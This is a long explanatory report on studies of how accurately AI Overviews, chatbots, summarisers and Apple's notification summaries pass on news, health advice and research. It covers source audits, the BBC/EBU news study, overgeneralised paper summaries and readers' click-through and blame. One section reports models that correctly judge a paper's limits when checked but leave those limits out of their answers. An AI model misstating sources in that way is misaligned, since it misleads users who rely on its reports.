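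For the Chinese searches, the two engines cited 3,183 domains between them but had only 103 in common. Baidu's most-cited domain accounted for 27 per cent of its references, compared with 6.6 per cent for Google's most-cited domain, and Baidu's top domains mostly belonged to Baidu itself. The answers were still broadly alike. Li and colleagues scored their similarity in meaning, with 1 as the closest match, and the median for the Chinese answers was 0.81. They did not test whether the sources supported the answers, and two answers can score as similar even if both are wrong.

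### Correct answers without full support

The software company Oumi tested the accuracy of AI Overviews as well as their fidelity to sources. The New York Times requested the analysis, according to the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times story, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi used OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. It ran the questions through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

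Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent between the two tests, but the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support also rose, from 37 to 56 per cent. The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 per cent (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40 per cent (0.91 × 0.44), close to the 39 per cent that Webb reports for the second test. Webb suggests that models which reason at length before answering may invent more details, but has not shown that this caused the decline.

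Oumi's examples include one error that came partly from the sources and another that contradicted a correct source. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google gave 1987, although the museum opened in 1986. Its three links led to a Facebook post that did not mention the opening, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. When Google linked to a list of Classical Music Hall of Fame members that correctly included the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, it stated in its overview that there was no record of his induction.

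An overview can also accurately repeat a source that is false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, published a blog post ranking himself first among journalists at a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up. A day later, Google named him as the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist and cited his victory. An audit that only compares overviews with their sources would not count this as an error, because the blog post supports the claim.

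The New York Times estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The estimate applies Oumi's error rate to more than five trillion searches a year, assuming that every search produces an overview and every question is as hard as those in SimpleQA. If overviews appeared only as often as they did in Xu and colleagues' data, the same calculation would give about seven million an hour. That figure is also only a rough illustration, because the data covered trending searches, which are not typical of all searches, and easier questions would probably produce fewer errors.

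### Health, pregnancy and baby care

Agnoli and colleagues tested overviews with much longer questions. In September 2026 they gave Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set that OpenAI built for testing AI systems. The questions averaged 44 words, and Google produced an overview for 96.4 per cent of them.

The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and used an AI checker from Oumi to compare it with its cited pages. About half of the 24,060 statements could not be scored, including 20.8 per cent that made factual claims without any citation. The checker found support for 47.1 per cent of the remaining 12,175.

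To find out how often the checker was wrong, two people judged 100 of the statements. The checker had recognised 76.1 per cent of the statements that people considered supported, a rate called its sensitivity. It had also recognised 90.9 per cent of those they considered unsupported, which is its specificity. Agnoli and colleagues used these rates to correct the result:

(observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

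= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567.

Their best estimate is therefore that the cited pages supported 56.7 per cent of the statements. The uncertainty range is wide, from 45 to 69 per cent, because the human check was small.

They also assessed the medical content, using the language model GPT-4.1 to apply criteria that physicians had written for each HealthBench question. The criteria gave points for what a good answer should include and deducted points for harmful or inaccurate advice. The overviews earned 54 per cent of the available points for accuracy and 22 per cent of those for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content rather than false statements, so the 54 per cent score does not mean nearly half the advice was wrong.

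Physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22 per cent of these overviews contained such a claim. One dangerous example recommended checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. But the overviews recommended care with suitable urgency for 95 per cent of the emergency questions.

Support from the cited pages did not predict the medical scores. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The quality of the cited pages also predicted little. Agnoli and colleagues measured quality with two checklists for health websites, covering things such as authors' credentials, dates and disclosure of funding. The two checklists had correlations of 0.10 and −0.05 with the medical scores.

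Nearly 18 per cent of Overviews for high-risk questions had no citations, compared with 6 per cent for low-risk questions. Among shorter questions, the figures were 7.5 and 4.3 per cent, so much of the gap may come from the unusual length of the HealthBench questions.

In an earlier audit of advice on pregnancy and baby care, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 questions through Google in April 2025. They compared overviews with featured snippets, which are passages that Google copies from a single web page and displays in a box near the top of the results. Overviews appeared for 84 per cent of the questions and featured snippets for about a third. Both appeared for 322 questions, and they were inconsistent with each other in about a third of those cases.

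Direct contradictions were rare, at 1.8 per cent of the 322 pairs, or about six cases. In one, the overview described lunch meat as generally safe in pregnancy and recommended heating it, while the snippet described it as unsafe. Different numbers were much more common, at 18.7 per cent. One overview gave baby acne "a few weeks or months" to clear, while the snippet gave it a few days to a couple of weeks. The remaining 11.8 per cent differed in other ways, such as the conditions or risks they mentioned.

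Hu and colleagues' figure is better understood as the chance that a parent who sees both boxes will find conflicting information. An inconsistency does not show which answer is wrong, or whether either misrepresents its source. Both could be faithful to pages that disagree.

Only 11 per cent of the overviews and 7 per cent of the snippets advised consulting a health professional. Hu and colleagues consider this worrying but acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. This advice matters more for a question about taking medicine during pregnancy than for one about how long baby acne lasts.

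### Why the figures differ

The audits produced very different percentages partly because they measured different things.

| Audit | Questions | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Each claim with the full text of all readable pages the overview cited | 89% supported |
| Webb (Oumi) | Difficult factual questions | Each claim with the passages that the links pointed to | 67% supported |
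| Webb (Oumi) | Difficult factual questions | The main answer with the known answer | 91% correct |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | Each paragraph or bullet point with the pages cited for it | 47% supported, about 57% after correction |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | The overview with physicians' criteria | 54% of accuracy points |
| Hu and colleagues | Pregnancy and baby-care questions | The overview with a featured snippet | 68% consistent |

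The same sentence can be judged supported or unsupported depending on which text counts as evidence. Suppose an overview about Dorrin Foods says "The company denies overcharging" and links that sentence to a parents' forum that does not mention the denial. Another sentence in the overview links to the *Harwick Courier*'s article, which does. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, the sentence is supported, because any page cited in the overview counts. Under Agnoli and colleagues' rule, it is unsupported, because its own link goes to the forum. Under Oumi's rule, the result depends on whether the link to the *Courier* points to the passage with the denial.

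Xu and colleagues' rule suits checking whether the overview added something that its sources lack. Agnoli and colleagues' rule is closer to the experience of a reader who clicks the link next to a sentence expecting to find the evidence there.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were also harder. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because support in their own data fell only from 52 per cent for the simplest questions to 46 per cent for the most complex. The AI checker's strictness explains some more, since people found support for 67 per cent of the 100 sampled statements and the checker for 54 per cent. But 67 per cent is far below the 95 per cent that Xu and colleagues found for health. Running all three methods on the same overviews would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the rules rather than the questions.

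Oumi's accuracy test covered only the answer to the question, not the other details in the overview, so the 91 per cent accuracy figure is consistent with the lower figures for source support.

### Google's reply

Google spokesman Ned Adriance told The New York Times that Oumi's study "has serious holes" and did not reflect what people actually search for. Google also objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and said it preferred a smaller, fact-checked version it had made. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on the two versions. If so, errors in SimpleQA cannot account for much of the result.

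The objection about unrealistic searches is stronger against Oumi and against Agnoli and colleagues, who used questions written to test AI systems. It is weaker against Xu and colleagues, who used searches trending on Google, and against Hu and colleagues, who took most of their questions from real Bing searches and reworded others.

Google says overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model works from search results. Some evidence supports this. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 working alone gave incorrect information 28 per cent of the time, according to the Miami Herald reprint, and Google says that overviews do better. But Xu and colleagues could not find 7 per cent of the claims in any cited page. Some of those claims may have come from videos or social media, but the figure suggests that the model still adds material when it has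 access to search results.

Google also appears to withhold some poor overviews. Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that were in the results page's code but hidden from the reader. About 16 per cent of these had little relevance to the question, compared with 1 per cent of the visible ones, and the hidden overviews agreed with the featured snippet less than half as often. Google does not publish its criteria for deciding which overviews to show, but its help page *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* describes how it checks answers and links and what website owners can do if it misattributes their content.

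Xu and colleagues want Google to publish performance targets for each subject and give independent researchers regular access to data. Their audit took considerable engineering work and covered only 40 days. With that access, researchers could repeat it routinely and check whether a model upgrade had made overviews more or less faithful to their sources.

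## How accurately do AI assistants pass on news and research?

In the largest test so far, journalists from 22 public broadcasters found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions in mid-2025. Poor or missing sources were more common than factual errors. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer models. Researchers have found a subtler fault in AI summaries of scientific papers. Some summaries get the findings roughly right but make them sound broader than they are, and the newest models still do this.

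### How the broadcasters tested the assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the full results of the BBC and European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study that supplied several examples in earlier sections. Broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The broadcasters tested the free versions, which most people probably use. Many normally block AI companies' software from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test.

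A total of 271 journalists then judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They also judged 353 answers to local questions, which the main figures leave out. There were five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** Are the facts right, and do direct quotations match the source?
- **Sourcing:** Do the sources support the claims?
- **Opinion and fact:** Can the reader tell which is which, and whose opinion it is?
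- **Editorialising:** Does the answer add a judgement that the broadcaster's article did not contain?
- **Context:** Does a non-expert get enough information to understand the answer?

For each criterion, the journalist recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant issue materially affected the answer. For accuracy, that meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. An answer that didn't link to any specific page was marked as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true.

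### What the journalists found

The table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The figures for quotations cover only answers that contained quotations, and those for editorialising cover only answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's content.

| Significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
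| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Facts | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Direct quotations | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialising | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% | 6% |

In the study, 20 per cent of answers had significant accuracy problems, either in facts or in quotations. Including minor issues, 81 per cent of answers had a problem of some kind.

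Gemini had the worst overall result because of poor sourcing, although it had the fewest answers with significant factual errors (94 of 675). It gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers, and it credited a broadcaster without linking to that broadcaster's content in 54 per cent. Without Gemini, the overall figure of 45 per cent would fall to about 34 per cent.

The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), is too strong. It puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45 per cent, but some of those answers may have been correct and only lacked a link.

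Other answers did misrepresent their sources. Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" in a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, but the BBC article it cited had "savage pay cuts". This changed her words more than her meaning. Perplexity made a worse alteration in an answer about Turkey. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet", which turned a statement of principle into a judgment about Turkey.

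Copilot presented as fact the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs, although several economists had refuted it. ChatGPT claimed that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The mistake about the order of events harmed the police, and the BBC journalist who judged the answer called it unfair to them.

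The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* sorts such errors into 38 types, 14 of which concern sourcing. One type is a claim with the wrong scope. For example, ChatGPT gave the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe" as seven, but that figure was for the UK alone.

### Comparison with the BBC's first test

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that BBC journalists found significant issues in 51 per cent of answers and at least some issues in 91 per cent. They also found that 13 per cent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Gemini did worst in that test too, with significant issues in more than 60 per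 cent of its answers, while Perplexity did best, at just above 40 per cent.

The EBU report compares this test with the BBC's own part of the 2025 study. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent. With samples of 362 and 237 answers, the margin of error for this 14-point fall is roughly 8 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but that change is within its margin of error of about 7 points. The clearest gains were in other areas, such as separating opinion from fact, where problems fell from 12 to 3 per cent.

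Two differences between the tests make the improvement harder to interpret. The BBC used paid versions of at least three assistants the first time and free ones the second, which could hide some progress. But the larger study required questions to be chosen further in advance, so they were less likely to cover fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to struggle with. That could make progress look greater than it was.

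The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second round seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In July 2026, people were still quoting the 45 and 31 per cent figures, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows.

The closest thing to a newer test instead measured whether AI systems correct false claims. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while AI summaries above search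 results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). The chatbots' results are encouraging, but a chatbot that rejects a false premise can still misquote the article it cites.

### Objections to the study

The broadcasters were judging answers about their own work, and they want more control over how AI companies use their content. CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between them fairer, but a journalist could still be strict with all of them.

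Some journalists may well have rated answers more strictly than others. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26 to 67 per cent across the broadcasters' evaluations. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found such issues in 53 per cent of the answers it evaluated, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). Some of this variation may reflect differences between languages, since assistants supplied links more reliably in English. But the report does not measure how often two journalists would have rated the same answer alike. Project teams did check that clear evidence supported every significant issue.

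This objection mainly weakens the figures for editorialising and context, which depend on judgement. NOS, a Dutch public broadcaster with a duty of impartiality, criticised the word "positive" in an answer about climate policy, but most readers would not notice it. The objection hardly affects the findings about missing links, invented web addresses and altered quotations, because anyone can check those. It also doesn't explain why three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, including Copilot, which gave the date he died in the same answer.

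The researchers suspect that the request to use a particular broadcaster's material prompted Gemini to write phrases such as "according to CBC News" without having a CBC source. Few readers are likely to begin a question with such a request, so Gemini's 72 per cent is a poor guide to its sourcing in ordinary use, even in 2025.

The models have also changed. By the time the report came out, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the ChatGPT answers, with a version of GPT-5. The percentages and the ranking of the four assistants therefore describe mid-2025 and should not be quoted as current. The list of error types is still useful because testers can check any model for them.

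News questions are probably harder than most, because facts change and old articles stay online. Not counting sourcing problems, 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The overall figure would not apply to questions about recipes or grammar. But the researchers chose common searches on which many of the broadcasters had published something, and did not pick difficult questions or try to trick the assistants, so people who use assistants for news do face this difficulty.

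### Summaries that claim too much

In the broadcasters' study, an assistant had to find sources as well as describe them, so the journalists could not always tell which step caused an error. Giving a model a single text to summarise removes that uncertainty, because the tester knows what the original says.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, did this with 200 abstracts, the short summaries that open scientific papers, and 100 full medical articles. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion. Suppose a study reports that attendance rose last winter at two Harwick schools that offered free breakfasts. A summary could broaden this by

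- making a claim about a whole category ("pupils who get free breakfasts attend more often");
- moving the result into the present tense ("attendance rises"); or
- turning the result into advice ("schools should offer free breakfasts").

These sentences could all be true. But a study of two schools over one winter did not establish that free breakfasts improve attendance everywhere, though they may well do so. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell how little evidence there was.

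The abstract of a paper on the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of either 0.75 or 1.5 mg had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks and had not affected body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 rewrote this as a statement that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and it added a claim about safety, which the conclusion had not mentioned. A doctor could make a worse decision by relying on that sentence. Yet a claim-by-claim check like the one Xu and colleagues ran on AI Overviews might pass much of it, because the paper does report that the drug worked.

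The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the summaries made from them, contained at least one broad conclusion. Every model received a plain request for a summary, and some also received a second version that told them not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
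| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that this resembles the way people told not to think of something end up thinking of it. They also suggest that models overgeneralise because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) adds another possibility. Language models in that study rated broad scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, while people disfavoured them.

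Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to do worse and that Claude models stay close to the original, but both conclusions need some qualification. ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude 3.7 produced twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts contained, only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5.

The models also did worse than human experts. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. That does not mean the share was nearly five times as large. If 20 per cent of the human summaries had contained one, odds of 1 to 4, the models' share would have been about 55 per cent:

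0.25 × 4.85 ≈ 1.21, and 1.21 / (1 + 1.21) ≈ 0.55.

Specialists writing for doctors also set a high standard for comparison. University press offices, which have reasons to make research sound exciting, might do little better than the models.

The study's main weakness is that it counts trivial and serious changes alike. DeepSeek's summary of a paper on weight-loss surgery counted as an overgeneralisation partly because it changed "was associated" with less cancer to "is associated". Few readers would draw a different conclusion from the change in tense. The study also measured fidelity to the source rather than accuracy, so other research may justify some of the broader claims. Its figures for how often models widen a conclusion therefore don't measure how often readers are misled.

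### The newest models

No one seems to have rerun this experiment on models from 2026, but those models may still alter meaning. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found AI tools changed the meaning of texts even when asked only to correct the grammar.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested six leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a related task researchers often give assistants, checking whether anyone has already studied a question. Zyskind took 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference and kept those papers out of the search results. Zyskind asked each model about each question once as an ordinary request and once with a demand for a yes or no, based on the papers the model had found for its ordinary answer.

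OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no for 98 per cent of the questions but said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. Across the six models, this gap ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points. One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used far more of each person's history.

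Some of this hedging may be reasonable, since most research builds on similar earlier work. Zyskind also defined a plain answer strictly, excluding any that called the question open but described earlier papers as having done most of the work. The gap shrank when all six models received the same list of papers. On average, they then judged 92 per cent of the questions unstudied and said so plainly for 52 per cent.

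The claims about individual papers are better evidence that the models misreport research. The models' answers to the 40 questions included 43 claims that a cited paper answered or nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. They could evidently identify a paper's limits but left them out when writing an answer.

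Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgements. The correlation between capability and the size of this gap was 0.81.

Changing how the system assembled its answer helped much more than changing the instructions. Telling the models to state their verdict first raised the share of plain answers from 52 to only 63 per cent, because they then described earlier work in ways that made the question sound partly answered. Zyskind then used a fixed template that combined each model's yes-or-no judgement with its separate checks of the cited papers. With the same lists of papers, the template raised the share to 92 per cent. For Astra, using its own search results, the share rose from 8 to 95 per cent.

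## Do readers check a rewritten message, and whom do they blame when it is wrong?

Few readers open the sources behind an AI summary, and people are less likely to visit any website when Google puts a summary above its results. People who notice a mistake in an AI summary of the news tend to blame the news organisation as well as the AI company. Some of the best-known mistakes appeared on iPhones in the winter of 2024–25, when Apple displayed false headlines next to the names and logos of news organisations that had not written them.

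### Apple's false news alerts

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's phones, tablets and computers, can condense several alerts from the same app into a single message on the lock screen. Apple says this lets people "scan for key details". It launched in the United Kingdom on 11 December 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature*, and the BBC complained about it within days.

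The table compares four of the false lines with the news behind them.

| App and date | The news | Apple's version | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 21 November 2024 | The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for the arrest of Israel's prime minister | "Netanyahu arrested" | A warrant became an arrest |
| BBC News, December 2024 | Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an insurance executive, had an outburst outside court | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | The event never happened |
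| BBC News, 3 January 2025 | Luke Littler won the semi-final of a darts championship | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | A semi-final became the title, hours before the final |
| BBC Sport, 3 January 2025 | A story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian tennis player | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | Merging of two entities |

The New York Times example comes from a screenshot that a journalist at the news site ProPublica posted online. The BBC could not verify the screenshot, and the newspaper declined to comment.

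Most of these false lines appeared alongside accurate ones. The message about Mangione also correctly summarized news from Syria and South Korea, and BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* notes that the other items in the Littler alert were correct too. A reader who already knew the other news would have had more reason to believe the false line. The Nadal line contained a clue to the error, because Nadal is Spanish, but a tennis fan who spotted the mistake would probably have thought the BBC had made it.

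Apple did not respond to the BBC's complaint until 6 January 2025, when it promised a software update to make clearer when the text was a summary by Apple Intelligence. It also said that the feature was optional and still in testing, and that users could report errors. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, replied that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users", according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. The National Union of Journalists also objected to making the public second-guess the news they receive.

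In mid-January, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps after another false summary, this time of Washington Post alerts. Apple kept the summaries for other apps but italicized them. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes RSF's demand that Apple not bring the news summaries back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

No newsroom could meet that standard either, since journalists also make mistakes in headlines. But the BBC answers for its own headlines and can correct them when they are wrong. It had no such control over the line about Mangione, which Apple's software wrote after the BBC had sent an accurate alert.

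### The return of the summaries

Apple restored news summaries on 22 July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, its iPhone operating system, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). They returned for the general public that September, with three additions:

- **A warning during set-up.** AppleInsider gives the text, which Apple shows in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information."
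- **A permanent caption.** Each news summary is in italics and carries the words "Summarized by Apple Intelligence".
- **A second chance to refuse.** The first summary from a news app comes with buttons to continue or turn the feature off.

Only news and entertainment summaries get the caption, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. A summary of messages from a colleague or a school is italicized but has no caption, although a mistake in it could also cause trouble.

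The summaries may have improved. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, Ryan Christoffel recalls seeing about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps on the old system and none on the new one. He also found no reports of new controversies in the first month. But this is one person's memory, and the lack of reports is weak evidence because readers who believe a false summary don't know to complain.

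A later audit gives some reason for caution. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the research organisation AI Forensics, tested the language model that Apple Intelligence runs on the device. AI Forensics gave the model 900 descriptions of social situations that left some connection open. The model invented a connection in 15 per cent of its summaries, and 72 per cent of those inventions followed a stereotype. A much smaller Google model invented a connection in 6 per cent.

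A similar problem could arise if a school wrote, "The cook spoke to the driver after the complaint about lateness." The message doesn't specify who was late, but the model might write that the driver was. Real alerts are usually less ambiguous than these test cases, so the 15 per cent is not an error rate for news summaries. Nobody appears to have published one. The result does show that the model can add a detail the writer didn't specify, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot know that the model added it.

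### Why the logo mattered

A person who asks ChatGPT about the news knows that ChatGPT wrote the answer, but it was much harder to tell who wrote Apple's first news summaries. They appeared where the news app's own alerts normally appear, under the app's name and logo, and the only sign of Apple's involvement was a small icon. Readers who did not recognise the icon would naturally have taken "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" for a BBC headline.

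The BBC logo affects checking as well as blame. People who trust the BBC do not usually check its headlines against another source, and by showing the logo, Apple gave them a reason to trust words that the BBC had not seen.

The new caption partly addresses this problem by naming the intermediary every time, but it cannot show which part of a summary is wrong. A reader who saw the Littler alert with the caption would have learned that Apple had condensed something, but not that the final had not been played yet.

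Meta's automatic translation has presented an error even more directly as someone else's words. In July 2025, the office of Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada, the state's main language, about paying last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's software mistranslated it into English as a statement that Siddaramaiah himself had died. He protested, and Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem.

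In this case the originator was also the subject, and his own office appeared to be announcing his death. The original was available for comparison, but most people who rely on a translation cannot read the original, so the readers most likely to be misled were the least able to check. They might still have noticed the error because he was described as paying his last respects after dying, but few translation errors are so absurd.

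### How often people click

The best evidence on clicking comes from an experiment with Google search. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer. They installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each person to one of three groups and recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The first group used Google as normal. For the second, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. The third had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

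Google produced an overview for about 42 per cent of the searches. For those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks on ordinary, unpaid results per search, while those whose overviews the extension had removed made 0.61. The overviews therefore reduced clicks by

(0.61 − 0.38) / 0.61 ≈ 38 per cent.

The overviews also made a search 33 per cent more likely to end without a click. When a search did not trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen have since revised the paper, and according to PPC Land, the June 2026 version puts the drop in clicks at 39.8 per cent and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5 per cent.

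The effect was concentrated in searches where the overview appeared at the top of the page. It was somewhat stronger among older people and those who felt comfortable with AI tools. The results for AI Mode are less reliable, because many people left that group and others installed software to get around the restriction. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers much less than people using ordinary Google search.

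Not all of the lost clicks would have been checks, because someone who opens a website after a search may just be looking for the answer. But a person who never leaves the results page cannot find out that an overview has misrepresented a website. People could also check by searching again with different words. If overviews prompted much of this, the group that saw them should have searched more, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches.

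Agarwal and Sen surveyed participants at the end of the two weeks and found that removing the overviews had not changed how satisfied people were with their searches or how easily they felt they had found information. They conclude that the overviews take visitors from publishers without measurably benefiting users. The result also suggests that any errors in the overviews did not bother people much. If unsupported claims were anywhere near as common in these overviews as in Xu and colleagues' audit, many participants must have read some without noticing or minding.

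An observational study comes closer to measuring whether people check. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the browsing of about 900 US adults in March 2025. According to spokes-wiki's *Pew Research — AI Overviews suppress clicks (neutral field study)*, people clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI summary, about half the rate for pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only about 1 per cent of those visits.

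Pew could not control which searches produced a summary. Google shows summaries more often for questions, and many questions have short answers that leave little reason to click, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. The 1 per cent figure is still informative, because the links inside a summary are supposed to support what it says.

Links can attract more interest in other settings. Before launching AI answers in its website's search, *The Washington Post* tested them in a randomized experiment in October and November 2024. Of the 37,561 readers in the analysis, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results, with citations to up to five of the newspaper's articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) concludes that AI search diversified readers' collective attention. But these readers had come to a newspaper's website to look for articles, while many people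 who use Google want a quick fact. Reading more widely is also not the same as checking an answer against its sources.

### What labels do

No published experiment appears to have tested whether Apple's caption or its red warning leads people to open the original article. Research suggests that similar labels make readers more doubtful without helping them tell true from false.

*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it and less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

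If Apple's caption works in the same way, it would have made readers a little less sure of both the false claim that Littler had won the championship and the true claim that flu cases were rising. Readers would still have had to check both to know which to doubt. Some readers may check a message when they see a label, but Altay and Gilardi's results do not show this because they measured only belief and willingness to share.

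Where a warning appears probably matters too. Apple shows "Verify information" when a person sets up the feature, perhaps months before a false summary arrives. Google warns about mistakes in AI Overviews on a help page that most searchers have no reason to visit. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* called Apple's original promise of clearer labels "rather mild".

### Whom readers blame

The BBC released research on audiences' views of AI assistants in October 2025, separate from the broadcasters' test of the assistants that the EBU published at the same time. Just over a third of UK adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. The BBC also found that people who see errors in AI summaries of the news blame news providers as well as AI developers, even when the assistant caused the error.

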